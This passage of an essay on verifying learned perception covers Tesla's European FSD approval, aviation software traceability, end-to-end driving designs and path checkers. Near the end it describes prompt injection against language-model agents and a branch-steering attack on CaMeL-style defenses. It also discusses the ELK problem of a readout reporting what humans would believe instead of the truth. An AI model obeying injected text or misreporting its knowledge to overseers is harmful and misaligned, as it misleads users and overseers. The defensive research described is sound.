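The drivers who tested the system may also differ from the customers who use it. In Finland, Tesla's test permits allowed only the company's own drivers to use the system. If RDW's 1.8 million kilometres also came mainly from professional test drivers, they provide little evidence of how attentive a customer would be after using the system every day for six months.

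A driver whose hands are off the wheel needs an extra movement to take control, and the wheel may be turning at the time. If that movement takes half a second, a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers another 14 metres. Traficom adds that the system sometimes reacts faster than a person can, so drivers have to anticipate its mistakes. They can't do this by observing its perception, because a driver who sees a pedestrian ahead can't reliably tell whether the network will respond. Traficom still views the system positively overall, and often found its decisions safer than a human driver's.

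### Objections and the EU vote

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. Its main objection, in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), is that no public evidence shows a benefit beyond that of the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems that EU law already requires. ETSC also asked how the car recognises that a driver is holding a phone, whether RDW had tested the system at night, and how RDW had assessed over-reliance over weeks or months. American investigators had recently concluded that over-reliance on driver assistance contributed to two fatal crashes. ETSC also cited American investigations into FSD's traffic violations and its response to poor visibility.

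RDW has answered some of these points in public, though its June explanation followed a debate in the Dutch parliament and doesn't mention ETSC's letter. It now requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of annual ones. It maintains that it did not rely on Tesla's data alone. This became more important on 15 June, when, according to ETSC, Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. On the American investigations, RDW said in April that European cars use different software, so the two versions are not comparable. That may well be right, but then billions of miles of American driving can't support the European approval.

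RDW's explanation doesn't mention night driving or long-term over-reliance. RDW says the commercially sensitive information it receives from manufacturers limits what it can publish. Outsiders therefore have to trust its judgement on these two questions, where the driver matters most. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe also has no equivalent of the NTSB to examine crashes.

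Speed limits have caused a separate dispute. Drivers can set the system to go up to 50% above the limit it detects, but it cannot exceed 120 kilometres per hour on Finnish motorways. On a road with a limit of 80, the car can therefore travel at 120, where its braking distance is 2.25 times as long as at 80. Traficom reports that the margin is justified partly by a weakness in perception, because without it the car might drive too slowly after misreading a limit. Sweden has indicated that it may oppose EU-wide recognition over speed limits. Denmark has approved the system, and its road authority says that drivers bear full responsibility for their speed, Just Auto reports.

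*EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in granting the system national approval. Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, a name it adopted after regulators objected to "Full Self-Driving". Approval for the whole EU requires the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The responsible committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting. The Commission postponed the next meeting to 15 December 2026, when a vote is possible (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026).

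France will vote in favour of authorising Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level, according to Emirates 24|7's *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make safety-relevant changes before EU-wide approval. The version that member states authorise may therefore differ from the one that RDW tested.

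ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the member states vote to authorise Tesla's system, the Commission must propose changes to UN Regulation No. 171. ETSC objects that the committee meets behind closed doors, although its decision could set the policy for all hands-off driving. Traficom expects the legal changes to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology.

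### Traceability in aviation

Aviation depends even more heavily on traceability. DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept for aircraft software, requires developers of critical software to trace its code to detailed requirements, and to trace those to the requirements for the whole system. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

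Suppose a neural network has to detect a runway in camera images from 3 kilometres away in rain. The code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, so developers can trace all of it to requirements and test it, and a few images may exercise every line. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no requirement corresponds to an individual weight. A network that can't recognise a runway could therefore have the same code coverage as one that can.

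Testing alone can't make up for the missing trace. The usual target for failures that could destroy an airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours, and by the 3/p rule, demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours without a failure. Authorities don't require that much testing for ordinary software because they rely on a strict development process. Learned vision weakens that process at the step from detailed requirements to code.

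In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed tracing requirements to data. Developers would first define the conditions in which the network will operate, then show that the training and test data cover them. They would then verify the trained network, and verify it again on the aircraft's computer. Covering the conditions can take a great deal of data. Ten distances, five intensities of rain, eight sun angles and 20 runways make 8,000 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination would require 24 million independent images in total, without a miss.

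The concept paper is guidance and not law. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn its approach into detailed specifications, and accepted comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. The first edition is meant to cover networks that finish learning before they enter service, so their weights stay fixed in flight. The standard was still a draft at the end of 2025. Until authorities accept a finished version, a company that wants to certify a learned camera system has to agree with the authority on each project about what evidence will replace the missing trace.

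## Whether advanced AI can keep engineered perception

Standards and regulators leave manufacturers largely free to abandon engineered perception. Whether manufacturers should keep it depends on how much it reduces performance and on what engineers could still prove with it once a much more capable network does the driving.

### The case against fixed interfaces

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper, while built-in knowledge helps at first but later hinders progress. Early vision programs, for example, looked for edges, cylinders and hand-designed image features, and deep networks performed much better without any of these.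 Sutton advises researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space and objects, because space and objects are endlessly complex.

This history is convincing evidence that a network should learn how to process an image, but weaker evidence that it should learn what to report. *DeepDriving* learned how to process images, but people chose the 13 quantities it reported. Even AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games, relied on rules written by people to determine which moves were legal and who had won. Sutton's argument is about performance, whereas a proof needs terms that people have defined, like these quantities and rules.

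Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, argues more specifically in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that separate modules are "leaky abstractions" and that a single network is consistent with the bitter lesson, the observation that general methods that scale with computation tend to beat hand-engineered ones. In one example, a car must choose between driving through a large puddle and going around it on the oncoming side. The right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far the car can see, so separate rules about puddles and lanes aren't enough. In another, a car waits for chickens to cross the road. Their leg movements show whether they intend to cross, but an engineer designing an object list would be unlikely to include a field for leg movements.

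In a June talk with the same title, Elluswamy called interfaces "artificial bottlenecks" and said that later stages need information about errors in earlier ones. Engineers could pass on probabilities as well as positions, but Elluswamy thinks this does not work well in practice. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports another advantage, that training corrections flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs. That is a reason to train the parts together, but not to remove readable outputs, since UniAD trains its parts together and still has readable outputs.

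Tesla benefits commercially from this view because it has sold millions of cars without lidar. The June talk includes advice to buy a Tesla for listeners who don't own one, and its evidence is mainly selected videos and Tesla's own crash statistics.

### Driving with and without specified outputs

Guan and colleagues point out that developers can use perception labels only in training, to help the network learn useful features, or can keep the labelled outputs available while the car drives.

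The labels are now nearly unnecessary in training. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a planner called TransFuser with and without two extra tasks, drawing an overhead map of the scene and detecting other road users. They scored its planned paths out of 100 for collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar criteria. They then repeated the comparison with each of five large general-purpose vision models, training the planner's internal features to resemble those of that vision model.

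| Training of TransFuser | With perception labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No vision model | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Least helpful vision model | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Most helpful vision model | 89.3 | 89.1 |

A good vision model almost entirely replaced the labels. The highest-scoring planner in the study, at 92.3, also had no perception labels.

*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that labels shape a network around what annotators chose to mark instead of what the planner needs. Its planner proposes 64 paths, projects each one into the camera images, and examines the image regions along it. The planner learned without boxes or maps and scored 8.11 on a test of rare situations, which uses human raters' preferences to score driving from 4 to 10. This was the best result in the comparison, but the next best was 8.08, and the systems differed in many ways besides their labels.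 The technique also improved a planner that did use perception labels.

These results concern labels as a training aid. Testing whether an interface discards too much requires restricting the planner to what passes through it. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) did this with UniAD, keeping its perception unchanged and replacing its learned planner with sixteen textbook ones. The textbook planners could read only UniAD's explicit outputs (tracked objects, forecasts, occupied cells and road masks), the car's own motion and a navigation command, while UniAD's planner could also use the learned features.

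In a photorealistic simulator, nine of the sixteen planners drove better than UniAD's. The best, a textbook planner, scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. It searches for a path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts speed and steering to avoid the forecast positions of moving ones. It hit a standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner did so in 31. Choosing the best of sixteen slightly overstates the gain, but the gain is about seven times its standard error.

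A better planner therefore helped more than access to the information that UniAD's interface discards. However, UniAD dates from 2023, and a learned planner of another design scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator also adds only cars and does not penalize using the oncoming lane. The textbook planner gained nothing against cars that steered at it, because UniAD did not forecast their turn. Failures like this follow from Elluswamy's argument, although UniAD's own planner, which had the extra features, did no better.

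Discarding information can help a learned planner. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that represents the surroundings as a grid of 10,000 cells, and compressed the grid before it reached the planner. The car successfully completed 36% of its simulated routes with all 10,000 cells, 57% with 375 compressed cells and 41% with 240. With the full grid, the planner had paid attention to distant, hidden or irrelevant places, probably because it had memorised landmarks from the training routes. The average error of the planned paths was almost the same with 10,000 cells as with 375, so a test that only compared paths with recorded driving would have missed the improvement.

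Elluswamy acknowledges the same danger, that a network reducing about two billion pieces of input to a steering and an acceleration value can easily learn to brake because tree branches are moving. But people didn't assign meanings to Holtz and colleagues' compressed cells, so their result supports a narrow interface but not a readable one.

*Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) tested readable categories directly by training driving networks on images in which every pixel had been reduced to a category such as road, vehicle or red light. Six categories worked better than fourteen, took less effort to label and produced less variation between training runs. A small set of categories can therefore be enough for driving, but omitting even one can cause many failures, as happened when the six were reduced to five.

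All these models learned from research datasets. Tesla's fleet can record 500 years of driving a day, according to Elluswamy, and a planner trained on the most interesting parts of that data might make much better use of the information that an interface would discard. At research scale, at least, a designed interface seems to reduce performance only slightly, and the loss depends more on the quality of the planner than Tesla argues.

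### What the companies have kept

None of the leading companies has removed readable outputs completely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces both objects and embeddings, which are learned vectors without assigned meanings. A vision-language model adds hints about rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A decoder uses the results to predict what other road users will do, draw a map and propose paths. The components pass information mainly through the embeddings, but Waymo can use the objects and road elements to check the paths, run simulations and score the driving.

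Nvidia runs two systems side by side. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry event, a classical stack and a reasoning model each propose a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. Nvidia compresses its 34-billion-parameter model to about 2 billion parameters for use in a car. The smaller model is easier to verify but is still about 14 times the size of the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

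*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes General Motors' design of the same name, in which a path generator receives both embeddings and decoded tracks and maps. Guardrails then check whether the path is physically feasible, stays within drivable space and keeps safety margins. Agarwal, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, claims that the design combines safety with scale but gives no test results.

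Mobileye has defended explicit structure longest. A 2023 blog post co-written by its chief executive, Shashua, called end-to-end learning "neither necessary nor sufficient" for self-driving, as quoted in the online forum thread *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"*. In 2024 Mobileye proposed three subsystems: a primary one that proposes a path, a guardian that checks it, and a fallback that supplies another path if the guardian rejects the first. The car goes wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently in one of every 1,000 cases, at least two fail together in about three cases per million. The independence assumption is as hard to justify here as it is for separate sensors.

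Wayve, a British company, is closer to Tesla. Its network produces a safety map of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Wayve's engineers think that hand-written safety rules become brittle in unusual situations. Nissan, a customer and investor, told Reuters that it was difficult to see how the system makes decisions.

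Tesla's network also produces readable outputs, including vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries. In February Elluswamy said that developers can attach these outputs during training and remove them for driving. In June he said that Tesla can "make guarantees" about rare situations by checking whether the model had understood a blocked road. This check is useful for debugging, but it doesn't guarantee anything, because a network can report the blockage correctly and still steer the car into it.

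| Company | What the path planner uses | Check on the planned path | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Embeddings, with objects also available | Separate validation layer | Has a long lead in testing, sensors and maps |
| Nvidia | Separate classical and reasoning stacks | Arbitration between two paths | Sells the chips and software that run both |
| General Motors | Embeddings, tracks and maps | Guardrails | Wants one design for all its products |
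| Mobileye | Several subsystems | Guardian and fallback | Sells systems built on this approach |
| Wayve | Features of one network | Learned safety map | Licenses software that needs no detailed maps |
| Tesla | Features of one network | Two copies of the network check each other | Sells cars that rely on cameras |

Tesla's two copies run on separate chips, so they protect against a hardware failure but not against a perception error that both copies make.

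The companies' public arguments tend to match their interests. A Waymo vice-president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar, but Waymo has not published the tests behind that claim. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt would also favour the company because of its head start.

### A list the planner can ignore

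Suppose a planner computes a braking request from an object list L and embeddings z. Engineers prove that the part that reads L requests braking at 5 metres per second squared whenever the list contains a pedestrian within 16 metres. The part that reads z can add or subtract up to 5 metres per second squared. Even if it subtracted almost nothing in every test, engineers can prove only that the planner requests at least 0, so their proof about L, though correct, does not guarantee that the car will brake.

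This is true of General Motors' design, and apparently of Waymo's. Engineers can recover the proof by removing z, as Look did, but the system then loses whatever useful information z carries. They can also limit how far the embeddings may change the request, which gives a weaker guarantee.

Most companies instead check the planned path. A checker that tests the path against the list of objects works like a safety filter, so its guarantee holds whatever the planner does, and would hold even for a far more capable planner. But the guarantee covers only listed objects. If the list omits a mattress on the road, the checker will approve a path over it.

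In Waymo's design, the same encoder produces the objects and the embeddings, so it can miss an object in both. Suppose the planner mishandles 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and a fifth of these failures happen because the encoder missed the person. A checker with perfect rules that uses the encoder's object list would prevent the other four fifths, leaving a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 that better rules cannot lower. Waymo calls its validation layer independent but has not said whether the layer has its own perception.

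*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a checker can achieve with good information. Its system combined an end-to-end network with written rules, such as giving way to an emergency vehicle approaching a junction. A conventional planner took over when the network's path looked too risky under these rules. In simulated encounters with vehicles running a red light, collisions fell by 89%. However, the simulator supplied the map and the other vehicles' true speeds and lanes, and identified the emergency vehicles, so the 89% is closer to an upper limit than to what a car could achieve with its own sensors.

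The checker can also contain learned parts. In August 2026 Waymo described its validation layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks paths against physical limits and traffic law, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. This description fits two designs. In one, the learned parts only estimate where other road users might go and a fixed formula makes the final decision, so engineers can still prove that the car never takes a path the formula rejects. In the other, a network makes the final decision, so the evidence about the checker is statistical, as it is for the planner.

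### Systems that perceive more than their labellers

A checker works well as long as its list contains most of what matters. In one of Elluswamy's videos, a Tesla begins to brake before the car ahead has visibly lost control, because that car is turning slightly too fast for a lane change. A list of positions and speeds might show nothing wrong, but a checker will normally allow a car to brake, so there is no conflict. Now suppose the planner detects a load about to fall from a lorry and plans a path over a solid line to avoid it. The list shows only an intact lorry, so the checker rejects the path as illegal. The more a planner perceives beyond the list, the more often the checker will wrongly overrule it.

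Engineers could try to extract the missing knowledge from the network by training a readout to answer questions such as "is the load about to fall?". Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center explained in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) why this may fail. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model may include the theft, but a person watching the video sees a diamond.

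To find out what the AI knows, developers train a readout on cases that people can judge. A readout that translates the AI's internal model and reports whether the diamond is there would do well, but so would one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two differ only when people are wrong, as in the theft, which is when developers most need the readout. This problem resembles a reasoning shortcut, but adding rules or a second task helps less when people don't know the right answer.

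Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose that labellers mark pedestrians in a million camera images, and in 2,000 of them miss a person who is hidden by glare but detected by the car's radar. A readout that reports these people will be scored as wrong on those 2,000 images, so training will favour one that predicts what the labellers would mark and therefore matches every label.

Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies, such as penalising readouts that are complicated or slow, and for each they described a case in which training would still select the wrong readout. They then offered prizes for better ideas and paid out $274,000, but no proposal solved the problem in the worst case. The problem may be easier in ordinary cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the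 name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple probes still recovered most of the correct answers, including on questions harder than those used to train the probes. But the researchers knew all the answers, so the experiment could not show whether probes can recover knowledge that people lack.

The problem is milder for driving than the vault example suggests, because later observations often reveal the truth. It is obvious within two seconds whether a pedestrian stepped off the kerb, and it may become clear whether an object was solid as the car gets closer. Developers can label the earlier image with the later fact and train a readout that is more accurate than any person looking at that image alone. This doesn't work for facts that no later observation reveals, or for a system that can influence the observations.

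### Agents that read web pages and screens

Language-model agents also have to perceive their surroundings, which are emails, web pages and screens. The text they read may contain instructions, a danger that cars mostly don't face. An email that asks the agent to forward the user's files can get it to do so, an attack known as prompt injection.

A designed interface can prevent much of this. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. The second model reads the email but can't use tools. It can only fill in typed fields, such as a number for the amount. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value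 came from, and checks each action against written policies. A policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has saved.

Text in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the email. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the second model behaves, just as a path checker's guarantee doesn't depend on the planner. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

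The guarantee doesn't cover whether the second model read the email correctly. If the invoice is for 80 euros and the model returns 800, the field contains a valid number from a permitted source, and the payment goes through. The invoice might also be a forgery. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop an email from making the model summarize it falsely. Engineers can reduce the damage by limiting the values, for instance to a maximum of 200 euros, so that even the worst misreading is affordable.

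FIDES, a later system from Microsoft researchers (2025), extends the idea by labeling data by both trustworthiness and confidentiality, and blocks actions that would improperly mix data with different labels. The approach is harder to use with screens, because an agent normally has to look at each screen before it can decide where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a trusted model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for the different screens that might appear. Agents using this method kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected agents.

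The same work identified a remaining attack, branch steering. A malicious page can't add a new action, but it can display a false button or message that sends the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. A plan with ten yes-or-no readings has up to 1,024 routes. Misreading is harmless if the user would accept every route, but if some routes are acceptable only when the screen is genuine, safety again depends on the agent's perception.

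### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is an ambitious attempt to carry proofs over to advanced AI. Its 17 contributors include the prominent AI researchers Bengio and Russell, as well as Seshia and a co-author of Reluplex. The paper proposes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. People could check the proof with a simple program, so they would not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

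The proof about the taxiing aircraft is a small working example. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the image generator. It also has the proposal's main weakness, because it covered only generated images. A world model for a driverless car would need either a similar account of how cameras turn street scenes into pixels or an assumed limit on perception error, and only testing can support that assumption.

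Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the world only as far as the symbols match it. A useful model of a city or a human body would need far more detail than anyone can write down, and nobody can measure the starting conditions it would require. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about rush-hour traffic.

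Supporters reply that the model can allow a range of possibilities, and that the system can switch to a simpler, safer controller when its sensors contradict the model's predictions. Both measures can help, but wide ranges make the AI overcautious, and the switch depends on sensors that may themselves be wrong. If a camera misses a pedestrian and the model predicts an empty road, the system finds no contradiction and does not switch to the safer controller.

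Another reply is that AI will soon write the world models. This would remove much of the labour but make the meaning of the variables harder to check. If the AI understands more than its reviewers, its model may contain a variable called "harm" that matches their judgement in every case they can examine but differs in others. A verifier can't detect this form of the vault problem because the proof would be valid.

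Work on the proposal is under way. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme designed by Dalrymple. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop an AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own, and that could estimate the risk of another system's actions. AI has also become much better at writing proofs and verification tools, as Vibecheck's second place in the verification competition suggests. Researchers have made less progress in tying a world model to real observations. The closest demonstrations with cameras, by Katz, Cai and their colleagues, still rely on simulated images. The approach is more practical where the inputs are already physical quantities, as in balancing an electricity grid.
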